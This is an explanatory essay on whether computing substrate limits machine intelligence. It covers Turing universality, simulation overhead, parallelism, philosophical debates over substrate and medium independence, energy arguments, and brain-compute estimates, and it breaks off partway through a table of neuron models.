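# Does the hardware matter? Universal computation, speed and parallelism as limits on machine intelligence

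## What a universal computer can do, and what universality leaves out

Universality is the ability of a computer, given enough time and memory, to run any program that any other computer can run. Nearly every general-purpose computer has it, from a telephone to a data centre. The idea dates from 1936 and underlies a familiar argument about artificial intelligence. If intelligence is a matter of running the right program, and any universal computer can run any program, then the substrate (the physical material and devices that carry out the computation) should not matter. Silicon chips would do as well as living neurons. Philosophers use the term "substrate independence" for the claim that what a system computes does not depend on its material.

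Universality guarantees that a machine can finish a computation eventually, but it sets no limit on the time, memory, energy or money required. A machine that needs a million years to answer a simple question may still be universal, even though it has no practical use. Anyone judging whether given hardware could run a general intelligence quickly and cheaply enough to be worthwhile therefore needs to know exactly what the 1936 result guarantees.

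### Turing's machine

The British mathematician Alan Turing wanted to settle whether a mechanical procedure could decide which formulas of logic are provable. To do this, he needed a precise account of what a clerk can calculate by following rules. *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936) describes an imaginary machine with very few parts. A tape divided into squares runs through it, and each square is blank or holds one symbol from a finite list. The machine scans one square at a time and is always in one of a finite number of internal conditions, now usually called states. The state and the scanned symbol together determine what the machine does next. It may write or erase a symbol, shift one square left or right, and change state.

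Turing's first example of a machine has four states and prints 0 and 1 alternately forever. In state 1 the machine prints 0, moves right and enters state 2. In state 2 it moves right and enters state 3. In state 3 it prints 1, moves right and enters state 4, and in state 4 it moves right and returns to state 1. These four rules define the whole machine, and more interesting machines have longer tables of the same kind of rules.

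A universal machine is possible because a table of rules can itself be written as a string of symbols. Turing coded each line of the table in a few letters. The first line above becomes DADDCRDAA: in state 1 (DA), on a blank square (D), print 0 (DC), move right (R), enter state 2 (DAA). The whole table can then be written on a tape as one long string. Turing designed a single fixed machine that, given any other machine's coded table, prints the same sequence as that machine.

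The universal machine imitates another machine through small, repetitive steps. It marks the part of its tape that records the imitated machine's present state and scanned symbol. It searches back through the coded rules, comparing letter by letter, until it finds the rule that fits. Then it copies out a new description of the imitated machine's entire tape, with the one change the rule requires, and begins again. Each move of the original machine takes many moves to imitate, and the number grows as the original fills its tape, because there is more to search and copy. This slowness did not matter to Turing, who was asking whether the imitation could be done at all.

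### What the Church–Turing thesis covers

Turing's proof concerns Turing machines. The claim that they can compute "anything that anyone could calculate" is separate, and is called the Church–Turing thesis, after Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church. The thesis is that a Turing machine can carry out every *effective method*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) defines a method as effective if it consists of a finite number of exact instructions, produces the result in a finite number of steps, could in principle be carried out by a human being with only paper and pencil, and demands no insight or ingenuity from that person.

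Turing defended the thesis by looking at what the clerk does. A person can tell apart only finitely many symbols, can take in only so many squares at a glance, and needs only finitely many "states of mind" to keep track of the work. A machine with a tape and a table can reproduce all of that. Other definitions also support the thesis. Church's earlier one, based on repeated substitution in formulas, is quite different from Turing's but picks out exactly the same class of functions, and so do later ones. Turing did not think any of this proved the thesis, and once wrote that "propaganda is more appropriate to it than proof".

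Turing proved that his universal machine can compute whatever any Turing machine can. Writers on the mind have often credited him with proving more. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* collects examples, including Daniel Dennett's statement that Turing had proved the machine able to compute whatever any computer of any architecture can. The difference hardly matters for ordinary digital computers, since each is equivalent to a Turing machine. It does matter for brains, because whether a Turing machine can imitate a brain depends on physics and biology as well as logic.

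The thesis also puts no limit on how long a computation may take. *What is the Church-Turing Thesis?* (Boker and Dershowitz, 2022) separates a mathematical version, about people with paper and pencil, from a physical version, about people with any device that physics permits. In both versions, the calculator has "finite but unlimited time" and unlimited supplies. That time can be very long. The truth table, the standard textbook example of an effective method, tests a logical formula by trying every combination of true and false for its variables. With 100 variables there are about 10^30 combinations, and a machine that checked a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years.

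Memory is a harder limit than speed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*, a real computer is universal only until it runs out of time or memory, whereas a true universal machine has unlimited memory. A slow processor only delays the result, but a program that needs more storage than the machine can reach will not run however fast the processor is.

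### What it costs to imitate another machine

Simulation overhead is the number of extra steps one machine needs to imitate another. Theorists first measured it by comparing Turing machines with different numbers of tapes. Extra tapes don't let a machine compute anything new, but they save time. Suppose a tape holds a text of a million symbols followed by a copy, and the machine must check that the copy is exact. A machine with two tapes can move the first text to its second tape and then compare the two texts symbol by symbol, which takes a few million moves. With one tape and one head, the obvious method is to remember a symbol, cross a million squares to compare it, and go back for the next, which takes about 10^12 moves in total.

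When a machine with several tapes takes t steps, a one-tape machine can always imitate it in roughly t² steps, and for some tasks it can do no better. *Combinatorial lower bound arguments for deterministic and nondeterministic Turing machines* proves that this quadratic slowdown is unavoidable in the worst case, even when the one-tape machine has a separate tape for reading its input. At 10^9 steps a second, a computation of 10^12 steps takes about 17 minutes on the machine with several tapes, but imitating it in 10^24 steps on the one-tape machine takes about 32 million years, even though both machines are universal in the same sense.

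One more tape removes nearly all of this slowdown. Hennie and Stearns showed in *Two-Tape Simulation of Multitape Turing Machines* (1966) that two tapes can simulate any fixed number of tapes in about t log t steps. Their method shows how much depends on organisation. Lipton (2010) explains the difficulty in *Programming Turing Machines is Hard*. If two tapes' contents are stored side by side on one tape, they fall out of line when one simulated head moves and the other stays put, and realigning them means shifting everything.

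To minimize shifting, Hennie and Stearns keep the symbols the machine needs next in a fixed home column and divide the tape on each side into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more columns, each with spare room. Most steps change only the smallest blocks, next to the home column. When these fill up or empty, the machine redistributes the symbols over a larger region, using its second tape as scratch space. Redistributing out to the i-th block takes about 2^i moves, but it leaves the smaller blocks evenly filled, so at least 2^(i−1) steps must pass before the machine has to reach that far again. Each block size therefore adds a number of moves proportional to t over the whole run. Only about log t block sizes are used, so the total is proportional to t log t.

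The table applies these overheads to the 17-minute computation, leaving out constant multipliers and using base-2 logarithms. It also includes a fixed thousandfold slowdown for comparison.

| Overhead | Steps | Time at 10^9 steps a second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^12 | 17 minutes |
| t log t (two tapes) | 4 × 10^13 | 11 hours |
| Fixed factor of 1,000 | 10^15 | 12 days |
| t² (one tape, worst case) | 10^24 | 32 million years |

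Taken literally, these figures shouldn't much worry someone who buys chips. One reader correctly objected beneath Lipton's post that the logarithm is an artefact of tapes. On a machine that can jump straight to any memory location, as ordinary computers more or less can, a universal program imitates other programs with only a constant slowdown. This is why old software doesn't take an extra 32 million years to run on a new laptop. But a constant can still be large, and the thousandfold slowdown in the table would be enough to ruin most businesses. The tape results show that one of two universal machines can be useless for a job the other can do, and that the difference may come entirely from how they reach their memory.

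### The extended thesis and the quantum exception

Computer scientists also have a stronger principle that covers speed, the extended Church–Turing thesis, under which the running times of all reasonable machines differ only polynomially. In Andrew Yao's version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, if a hardware device computes a function in time T(n) on inputs of size n, then a Turing machine computes it in time T(n)^k, for some fixed k that depends on the problem. Another version allows the Turing machine to make random choices.

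The word "polynomially" rules out growth like the truth table's, where each added variable doubles the work, but it allows the jump from 17 minutes to 32 million years, which is only k = 2. Theorists accept such losses because they want to sort problems into broad classes that do not depend on the machine. Even if the extended thesis is true, it allows far too much slowdown to guide a decision about hardware.

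The extended thesis may also be false. Unlike the original thesis, it is a claim about what physics allows, and quantum computers are the main reason for doubt. They work on qubits, parts that can hold 0 and 1 in combination. Writing down a general state of n qubits on an ordinary machine takes 2^n numbers, as Naru News' *What is a quantum computer?* (2026) explains. For 300 qubits that is about 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Reading the qubits yields only one combination, picked by chance, so the size of the state does not by itself prove an advantage. The machine gains only where wrong answers can cancel out. The best-known case is factoring large numbers, for which Peter Shor found a polynomial quantum method in 1994. No published method for ordinary computers matches it, but nobody has proved that none exists, so the case against the extended thesis is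 strong but not conclusive.

Experiments do not easily settle it either. *Quantum Computers Just Passed a Test That Classical Computers Fundamentally Can't* (Starr, 2026) points out that checking a quantum computer's results can require calculations too hard for classical machines. Naru News reports that, as of November 2026, no quantum computer could run large calculations while correcting its own errors.

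A working quantum computer would not speed up every computation either. The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, for which a proof appeared in November 2026, concerns how often a computer must read its input. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (Swayne, 2026) reports that the proof shows a quantum computer can need exponentially fewer reads than a classical one only when the problem has some structure to exploit.

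### Simulating physics is a different claim

David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, proposed in 1985 that a universal machine working by finite means can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. Many writers call this the physical Church–Turing thesis. The name can confuse readers, because Church and Turing were concerned with methods a person can follow, while Deutsch's principle covers storms, stars and brains, whether or not anyone could use them to calculate. Boker and Dershowitz distinguish it from both Church's and Turing's versions for that reason.

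Deutsch himself held that a Turing machine does not satisfy the principle, because quantities in classical physics vary continuously and a Turing machine moves in discrete steps. He proposed a universal quantum computer instead. A weaker claim is that a Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any chosen degree of accuracy. This remains an open question, though the known counterexamples rely on artificial models or on starting conditions that may not be physically possible.

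People who argue that a computer could in principle reproduce a brain need this principle rather than Turing's theorem. Like the theorem, it doesn't limit how long the computation can take. A perfect simulation of tomorrow's storm would satisfy Deutsch's principle even if it took a month to run.

### Work, depth, latency and throughput

Reasoning about deadlines requires measures that universality leaves out, and making a pizza illustrates all of them. The dough takes 10 minutes to mix, 60 to rise and 5 to shape. The sauce takes 25 minutes and the cheese 5. Assembling the pizza takes 5 minutes and baking it takes 10. Each minute of activity counts as one operation.

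The *work* of a computation is its total number of operations, here 120. The *depth* is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before. Here that chain is mixing, rising, shaping, assembly and baking, and its length is 90. A kitchen that can do only one thing at a time needs 120 minutes. If helpers make the sauce and grate the cheese while the dough rises, the time falls to 90 minutes, and more helpers can't reduce it further. In general, the time p workers need is at least the work divided by p, and at least the depth.

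*Latency* is the delay before one result is ready, and *throughput* is the total number of results produced per unit of time. If ten fully staffed kitchens make ten pizzas every 90 minutes, a hundred kitchens make a hundred. Throughput rises tenfold, but each customer still waits 90 minutes. Shortening the wait requires either faster steps, such as baking in a hotter oven, or a recipe with fewer steps that must be done in sequence. Some computations may have no such recipe, which would limit how much parallel machines can speed them up.

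Two universal computers can differ enormously on these measures. If a machine with a million cells updates them all at once for a thousand rounds, the work is 10^9 updates but the depth is only 1,000 rounds. A Turing machine can calculate the same result, but it has to update the cells one at a time, so its running time depends on the total work rather than the depth. Even if each update takes the same time on both machines and there is no other overhead, the Turing machine needs more than eleven days to do what the parallel machine does in one second.

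A universal computer with enough memory could run the program for a general intelligence, if such a program exists. But universality doesn't determine how long the program would take, how much hardware it would need, or what it would cost to run.

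## Deciding what it would mean for the substrate to matter

Someone who says that intelligence depends on its substrate may mean any of three things:

1. *Impossibility*: no other material could compute the same function at all.
2. *Speed*: another material could compute it, but too slowly to act in time.
3. *Cost*: another material could compute it in time, but only at a prohibitive cost.

A goalkeeper facing a penalty kick in football has about half a second to react. If no machine could work out where to dive from the kicker's movements, the impossibility claim would be true of goalkeeping. If a machine could work it out but needed a minute, the speed claim would be true. If it dived in time but used as much power as a city, the cost claim would be true.

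Universality is an argument only against the impossibility claim. If one universal computer can work out the dive from the sight of the kick, any other with enough memory can too, though perhaps too slowly or at too high a cost. Much of the philosophical dispute about substrates goes wrong because one side defends independence against the impossibility claim, while the other attacks it with evidence about speed or cost.

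### The case for independence

Functionalism is the view that something is a thought or a memory because of its role in a mind, meaning what causes it, what it causes and what behaviour follows. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam developed it in the 1960s, against philosophers who identified each kind of mental state with one kind of brain state. His main premise was multiple realizability, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* defines as the thesis that many distinct physical kinds can realize a single mental kind.

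Putnam considered it "overwhelmingly probable" that some psychological properties have different physical bases in different creatures. He thought it very unlikely, for instance, that remembering is one particular chemical process, since no creature without that process could then remember anything. Octopuses learn and solve problems with brains organised quite differently from ours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when unrelated species evolve similar traits, the physical basis of the trait will probably differ between them. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, calls Putnam's claim an empirical bet, and a less favourable one than it first seemed. Octopuses are also weak evidence about silicon, because their brains, like ours, consist of living neurons.

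The idea of medium independence applies more directly to computers. Mazviita Chirimuuta (2026), in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, traces the term to the philosopher John Haugeland, who applied it in 1985 to formal systems, such as chess or arithmetic, which consist of symbols and rules for changing them. A formal system stays the same in any medium that can keep its symbols distinct. Morse code works equally well with flashes of light, sounds or marks in a notebook, because only the difference between short and long matters. *The Medium-Independence of Computation, Neural Computing, and Neurotransmitters* (2026) explains that digestion, by contrast, consists of specific chemical changes to specific substances, so a process without those substances would not be digestion.

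Haugeland wrote that the medium does not matter "except, perhaps, for extraneous reasons of convenience". That exception covers speed and cost, which can reasonably be set aside when defining a computer but matter when buying one.

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, whom Cao quotes, applies the same idea to the brain in a thought experiment. He imagines replacing more and more brain cells with chips, each programmed to keep the input-output function of the cell it replaces. The person would in all likelihood go on speaking exactly as before. Thagard (2022), in *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism*, objects to a similar story on the grounds that real chips would be too large to connect with neurons inside the skull, run on different timing and need a different energy supply. He compares them to artificial hearts, which surgeons still used only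 as temporary replacements decades after they first implanted the Jarvik mechanical heart in a person in 1982. These are serious obstacles to the surgery, but they don't show that a chip couldn't compute what a neuron computes.

David Deutsch extends the argument from computers to thinkers. In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he says that an artificial device could do the job of a part of the brain by working out which electrical signals that part should send and which chemicals it should adjust. The only differences that matter between thinkers are then memory and speed, and added hardware can increase both. He concludes that people and an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full breadth of human intellectual ability, could come to understand the same things.

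The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, questioned whether human memory and speed can grow so freely. A reader commenting in the forum discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* objects more broadly that these quantitative limits amount to qualitative ones. If one thinker is a million times slower than another, a problem that takes the fast one an hour takes the slow one 114 years. Deutsch could correctly reply that the two still have the same range, but the slow one would die before reaching the answer.

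### Speed as part of intelligence

The philosopher Daniel Dennett believed that a machine made of any material would have a mind if it ran the right program fast enough. Dennett (1987), in *Fast Thinking*, also defended the possibility that no digital computer could ever control the swift, intelligent behaviour of a normal human being. He saw no conflict between these views, because digital computers might be too slow.

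Dennett begins with an imaginary creature that lives in a two-dimensional world. The wires in a richly connected brain would have to cross there, because five points on a plane cannot all be joined to one another without a crossing. Signals can take turns at these crossings, as cars do at traffic lights, and the mathematician John von Neumann proved that a universal machine can exist in two dimensions. The flat brain can therefore compute whatever a solid one can, but more slowly, because its signals have to wait. Dennett then makes the same point about computers that perform one operation at a time. They can in principle compute anything, but they take too long over tasks such as recognising patterns and searching memory, for which engineers need parallel hardware.

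Dennett argues that speed is "of the essence" for intelligence. A creature that can't understand its changing surroundings soon enough to fend for itself is not practically intelligent, however complex it may be. Speed matters only relative to events, so if everything that mattered happened a hundred times more slowly, a mind could slow down by the same factor and lose nothing. He compares two machines running the same program, one a million times slower because it is made from beer cans and string. They compute the same function, but only the fast one can guide a body through the world.

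Šekrst and Skansi (2021), in *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?*, similarly conclude that in conversation, a judge will more readily credit intelligence to thousands of networked computers that answer quickly than to a small machine that gives a brilliant answer very late. They connect this with the fact that a computation can reuse memory but not time.

Dennett's argument is strongest for tasks with externally imposed deadlines. A machine a hundred times slower than a person would be useless as a goalkeeper, but it might still be useful for a mathematical problem that nobody expects to solve this year. Whether the speed claim is true of a piece of hardware therefore depends on the task.

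His next step is more speculative. If each neuron is a tiny computer whose large molecules process information that affects when it fires, a chip simulating those molecules would be bigger than they are, and perhaps slower. It might then fail to keep up, even though electronic signals travel far faster than nerve signals. Dennett also reports an objection from the neuroscientist Rodolfo Llinás that a change in one molecule has to spread and grow before it can alter something as large as a nerve impulse, and that this slow process would use up all the time gained by being small. Dennett calls the argument "inconclusive at best, and very likely forlorn".

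He nevertheless bet that anything with the real-time cleverness of the *Star Wars* robot C3PO would have an organic brain in control. Language models on digital chips now hold fluent conversations in real time, so he would have lost that part of the bet. But he was also thinking of a body that moves and acts in the world, which conversation does not test.

### From what is computable to what is efficient

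Computational complexity theory studies how much time and memory computations need. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) argues that it should matter more to philosophy than the older theory of what is computable. Almost every problem people want to solve has turned out to be computable, so the useful question is how the resources required grow with the size of the problem, n. Theorists call a method efficient if the number of steps grows polynomially, like n², and inefficient if it grows like 2^n, as it does for the truth table. Aaronson likens this to the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book.

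Turing had shown that no mechanical procedure can decide which formulas are provable. One of Aaronson's examples is a restricted version of that question, which the logician Kurt Gödel raised in a 1956 letter, asking whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols. A computer can answer this by trying all 2^n strings of symbols, but for n = 1,000 the stars would burn out long before it finished. Computability theory therefore counts the restricted question as decidable, unlike the original, even though the procedure is useless in practice. A fast method for finding short proofs would change mathematics, and whether one exists is essentially the P versus NP problem, which is still open.

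Aaronson applies the distinction to the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person or a program and tries to tell which it is. He assumes, generously, that two people exchange at most 10^20 bits before one is satisfied that the other is conscious. A table could list every possible conversation up to that length, with the reply that a particular person would give at each point. The table is finite, so a computer could in principle store it and look up the replies. This refutes the claim that a computer could never converse like a person, without assuming anything about how brains work. But the table would have about 2^(10^20) entries, too many to fit in the observable universe.

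Someone who thinks that computers can't match people could still claim that any program that passes the test needs resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation, so that nothing much better than the table exists. Aaronson offers this claim to the physicist Roger Penrose, who had argued from Gödel's theorems that no machine can do what mathematicians do. The claim isn't trivially false, but Aaronson finds no compelling evidence for it and little hope of a proof, since theorists can't yet prove far simpler statements of the same kind. The mathematician Gil Kalai suggested to him that an efficient program might exist but take exponential resources to find. Language models count against both suggestions for the conversations they can handle, because engineers did find them and the computation they need doesn't grow exponentially with the length of the conversation.

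Complexity theory can't settle by itself whether the substrate matters, because it leaves out constant factors. Theorists count a method that takes n² steps as efficient whether each step takes a nanosecond or an hour. Chirimuuta points out that their analysis gives the resources an algorithm needs in any medium, whereas she is interested in what particular biological "hardware" makes feasible. If neurons do some job with a millionth of the resources that transistors need, the theory puts both in the same class, even though anyone using transistors still has to supply the extra resources.

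### Energy and materials

Thagard, a philosopher of science, bases his case against substrate independence on energy. He argues that real-world information processing depends on energy, and that energy depends on material substrates. He infers that information processing depends on material substrates, and therefore that substrate independence is false.

Thagard supports the first premise with evidence from biology as well as computing. The human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses about 20 per cent of its energy. He accepts a theory that our ancestors could support such large brains only after they learned to cook, because cooked food yields more energy for less effort. An animal that recognises predators too slowly dies, but faster processing takes more energy, much as running takes more than walking.

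To support the second premise, he cites neuromorphic chips, whose design borrows from the brain. They keep memory close to the parts that calculate and send a signal only when there is something to send. In early experiments, they used less energy than ordinary digital computers for the same task.

Thagard admits that the argument is "not strictly deductive", since A can depend on B and B on C without A depending on C. He deals with this by defining dependence causally: A depends on B if changes in B cause important changes in A. The last step of the argument has a larger problem. Changing the substrate may well change how much energy a computation uses and how quickly it finishes without changing what the system computes. Substrate independence usually means that what a system computes does not depend on its substrate, so Thagard's evidence does not refute it. His evidence gives good support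 to the claim that the substrate affects energy use, and some support to the claim that it affects speed.

His chip example also proves less about materials than he suggests, because neuromorphic chips and ordinary processors are both made of silicon. If one uses far less energy than the other, the saving comes from how its parts are arranged.

Thagard's conclusion is more modest than his title. He claims only that substrate independence fails in important real-world cases. He says that artificial intelligence remains possible, and allows that engineers might achieve it by methods that ignore how human minds work.

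### Could evolution afford to waste anything?

Chirimuuta, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, states the claim about resources more exactly. She calls a system practically medium independent if it meets two conditions. First, people could feasibly implement some formal description of the system in a fundamentally different material, such as inorganic matter in place of living cells. Second, that description accounts for all the system's known functional capacities, which for the brain are its cognitive ones. "Feasibly" means within the laws of nature and a reasonable estimate of the resources available to humans, without speculation about unrealistic new technology. A system that fails either condition is practically medium dependent.

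Most existing computers pass this test, because engineers could build a machine from different chemical components that did what a laptop does, even if less efficiently. But a computer can be universal in principle and still fail. Charles Babbage designed a mechanical computer in the nineteenth century, and nobody could build one of that kind big and fast enough to run Microsoft Word.

She argues that the brain fails, and her argument has four steps:

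1. Signalling costs energy, and nervous systems evolved under strict limits on energy and materials.
2. A system signals most cheaply when it uses as many of its material's physical properties as it can.
3. A practically medium-independent system has to leave most of those properties unused.
4. Evolution could not afford such waste, so the brain is practically medium dependent.

The first step is hard to dispute. Neurons take a lot of resources to build and maintain, so a large brain has to help an animal survive enough to justify them. Chirimuuta follows the neuroscientists Peter Sterling and Simon Laughlin, who find that most signalling in the brain relies on local chemical reactions that use little energy. The brain keeps its electrical pulses, called spikes, which use more energy, for messages that must travel far and arrive at a precise moment.

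For the second step she draws on Rahul Sarpeshkar's 1998 comparison of analogue and digital coding, which she illustrates with a forearm used for signalling. A digital code allows two positions, up and down, so one arm carries one bit. An analogue code uses the whole range of angles, so the amount of information an arm carries depends on how many angles the viewer can distinguish. If the viewer can tell 32 angles apart, one arm carries five bits, as many as five digital arms. Sarpeshkar showed that analogue computing can in principle use far less energy and far fewer components than digital computing, but it is more vulnerable to noise.

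That weakness limits how far the second step can go. To read 20 bits from a single arm, the viewer would have to distinguish about a million angles, each less than a thousandth of a degree from the next. Twenty digital arms do the same job easily. Exploiting more of a material takes few resources when a task needs little precision, but far more when it needs a lot. Chirimuuta accepts that most modern computing needs enough precision to justify the resources digital uses. She also says that most analogue computers are practically medium independent. One type calculates integrals with a rotating metal disc, but a rigid plastic disc would work just as well. So a system can gain efficiency from a physical property that several materials share.

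The third step rests on how digital electronics works. Only two ranges of voltage count, one for 0 and one for 1, and designers have to prevent everything else about the chip from disturbing them, which takes extra equipment such as cooling fans. In an earlier post, *The Case Against Medium Independence* (2024), Chirimuuta describes most of such a machine's physical properties as "wasted". Defenders of medium independence, including the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini, object to the word because a property can support a computation without carrying information, as the blood supply does in the brain.

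The fourth step requires only that a brain whose workings didn't depend on its material would have been far more wasteful than the one that evolved. As Chirimuuta herself says, the evolved brain need not be perfectly efficient. The claim is plausible, but it compares different ways of using living cells. Transistors were never available to evolution, so the way brains evolved doesn't show what transistors can do.

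She concludes from the brain's practical medium dependence that human-like AGI on digital hardware is not feasible. She uses a demanding definition of human-like AGI: a machine that achieves the full, integrated set of human capacities, including consciousness, by approximating the brain's own algorithms. She allows that artificial neural networks may have, now or later, an "alien" kind of information processing that people may wish to call intelligence.

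### What the defenders of medium independence reply

Zoe Drayson, another philosopher, answered an earlier version of this criticism. By Chirimuuta's account, Drayson grants that the physical properties of neural tissue affect how the brain processes information, just as the properties of silicon affect how a chip does. But she argues that to compute is to carry out a formal system, and no formal system depends on a particular material, so neural computation is as medium independent as electronic computation.

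Piccinini's argument starts from neural spikes, which look much the same whether they carry information about sound, sight or touch. Their rate and timing seem to be what matters, and a silicon circuit could reproduce both. He and Neal Anderson also point to the success of artificial neural networks modelled on the visual system. If a network on a chip can do part of what the visual cortex does, and researchers can learn about each by studying the other, some of what the cortex does must be separable from its material.

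Both replies answer the impossibility claim well, but Chirimuuta complains that they address only that claim. She writes that even if the brain does carry out a formal system, nobody is about to build another version that would take "a data centre the size of Asia".

She also doubts that anyone has shown that the brain implements a formal system. Danielle Williams's *Two senses of medium independence* helps clarify this doubt by separating descriptions of abstract objects, such as a Turing machine, from descriptions that are abstract because they leave details out. Engineers build a digital computer to fit a description of the first kind, so the description covers everything the computer is supposed to do. Neuroscientists arrive at the second kind by starting with a brain and leaving out most of its details. Experiments are needed to determine whether any of those details matter to intelligence.

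### Does the molecular detail matter?

Cao argues that much of the detail matters, because the brain's ways of processing information and of keeping itself alive are "inextricably intertwined". ATP, the molecule that supplies energy to cells, also carries signals between them. Nitric oxide, a gas, spreads through brain tissue and changes how neurons behave. Astrocytes, which are brain cells that do not fire spikes, directly control some behaviour in fruit flies, including the startle response. A chip that reproduced only a neuron's spikes would therefore not preserve the neuron's full input-output function, which Pylyshyn's story requires.

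Cao observes that reproducing the chemistry in software takes a massive amount of computation, even to simulate a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond. Simulating enough of these interactions together could be physically impossible in the time and space available. This makes it hard for current models to meet both of Chirimuuta's conditions. Artificial neural networks are feasible to run, but they leave out too much to account for everything a brain does. A simulation that included every relevant molecule might account for everything, but nobody could run it at the scale of a brain.

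Researchers still disagree about which details count. *The Medium-Independence of Computation, Neural Computing, and Neurotransmitters*, a conference abstract from June 2026, argues that certain neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between neurons, are part of what the brain computes with. If so, either some of the brain's cognitive operations are not computations, or some computations depend on their medium. On the other side, Chirimuuta cites a 2018 study in which an extremely simplified model of a patch of cortex performed surprisingly well compared with a more detailed one.

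A molecule can also matter to thought without anyone having to simulate it atom by atom. Weather forecasters use pressure, temperature and wind to summarise what air molecules do, rather than following each molecule. A model of the brain might likewise represent a neurotransmitter by a single number, its concentration. Evidence that a chemical affects behaviour shows that a model has to represent the effect, but not how much detail the model needs.

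### Copying a brain and matching its performance

The molecular dispute is mainly about copying, and a copy can require far more computation than a machine that does the same job. Simulating a pocket calculator atom by atom is beyond any computer on Earth, but another calculator, or a child with a pencil, can get the same answers with very little computation.

Chirimuuta could fairly reply that a calculator is a special case, because its designers made sure that a short description covers everything it is supposed to do, and nobody designed the brain that way. But someone who wants tax returns checked does not need everything a brain does. For a practical decision, her second condition can be weakened so that the description only has to account for the capacities the job requires, to the standard it requires. Cao's doubts concern the brain's functions as a whole. For very specific capacities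 under restricted conditions, Cao is "agnostic, or even optimistic", citing the success of artificial networks that reproduce parts of human vision and hearing.

Dennett had described the same gamble in 1987. Suppose programmers are building a system that plans actions and needs to know what is in front of it. They might replace all of vision with a stand-in that gives one of only 256 possible reports, or eight bits of information. They are betting that planning will still work with so little information. If it doesn't, they learn that this simplification fails and can try another.

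Nothing guarantees that a simplification good enough for general intelligence exists. Chirimuuta notes that artificial networks learn at very different rates from animals, and Thagard notes that people learn from far fewer examples than current machines. Details that artificial networks omit might explain these differences. If so, omitting them would lead to poor performance or high costs, which a buyer can measure without first working out what neurotransmitters do.

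### What a larger energy budget changes

As the brain evolved, it had to run on the energy an animal could get from food. Chirimuuta quotes figures of about 17 watts for a human brain and about 2 megawatts for a large computing cluster, which is roughly 120,000 times as much. An ancestor whose brain needed even ten times as much energy as ours would probably have starved. A company can waste far more energy than an animal could, as long as the results bring in enough money to cover the electricity.

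So the fact that evolution could not power a wasteful design does not show that people can't. To get from the brain's energy efficiency to her conclusion about digital hardware, Chirimuuta needs the further premise that a different material would require more extra energy than people can supply. Whether it would depends on the size of the overhead. Thagard reports an estimate from 2020 that an artificial neural network the size of a human brain would have needed half a gigawatt on the computers of the time, about the output of a nuclear power station. That is some 30 million times what the brain uses, but people can still generate it. An overhead of a trillion times would require 17 terawatts, about five times the world's average electricity use, and would make the project infeasible.

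Chirimuuta acknowledges that no one has yet worked out the real figure. She suggests estimating how much computation it would take to simulate the chemical as well as the electrical activity of a neural circuit, to see whether the obstacle is today's energy supply or something closer to a physical impossibility. The estimate would be for a faithful copy, which may need far more computation than a machine that only has to match what people can do.

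## Estimating how much computation intelligence needs

There are two ways to estimate how much computation a general intelligence would need. One is to estimate how much arithmetic it would take to do what the brain does. The other is to count the operations used by programs that already do some of what the brain does. Both estimates are usually expressed in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of these per second.

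Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), one of the most detailed brain-based estimates, which he wrote for the foundation Open Philanthropy. It estimates how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task a human brain can, given the right software. Only inputs and outputs count, so the system does not need to copy the brain's internal workings.

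### Counting signals at synapses

A synapse is a junction where one neuron passes signals to another. When a neuron fires a spike, the spike reaches the neuron's synapses and makes the receiving neurons more or less likely to fire. The simplest estimate multiplies the number of spikes arriving at synapses each second by the FLOP needed to model each arrival.

The brain has roughly 10^11 neurons, with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that if neurons fired an average of 1.8 spikes a second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Carlsmith therefore uses an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, rather than the 10 or even 100 that older estimates often used.

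The simplest model of a spike arriving at a synapse adds one number, the strength of the synapse, to a running total in the receiving neuron, which takes 1 FLOP. In a real synapse, the effect rises and fades over some milliseconds. Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOP for modeling this, well below Carlsmith's high figure of 100.

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10^11 | 10^11 |
| Synapses per neuron | 1,000 | 10,000 |
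| Spikes per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOP per arrival | 1 | 100 |
| Total FLOP/s | 10^13 | 10^17 |

Carlsmith finds it plausible that 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s is enough, including for learning. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at under 10 per cent. These are one person's careful judgments, and he says that neuroscientists have no consensus. Many earlier writers estimated between 10^12 and 10^17, but most of them did the same multiplication with slightly different inputs, so their agreement adds little evidence.

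### How complicated is a neuron?

The synapse count leaves out the receiving neuron's "decision" whether to fire. That looks harmless, since synapses outnumber neurons by thousands to one. But a simulation may have to update every neuron each millisecond whether or not a spike has arrived, and a thousand updates a second make up for the smaller number of neurons. The total then depends on what happens in each update. Carlsmith's figures for several standard models, scaled to 10^11 neurons, are roughly these:

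| Model of one neuron | FLOP per millisecond | FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Simple artificial neuron, updated every 10 ms | 0.1 | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich's simplified spiking neuron | 13 | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, with equations for the flow of ions | 1,200 | 10^17 |
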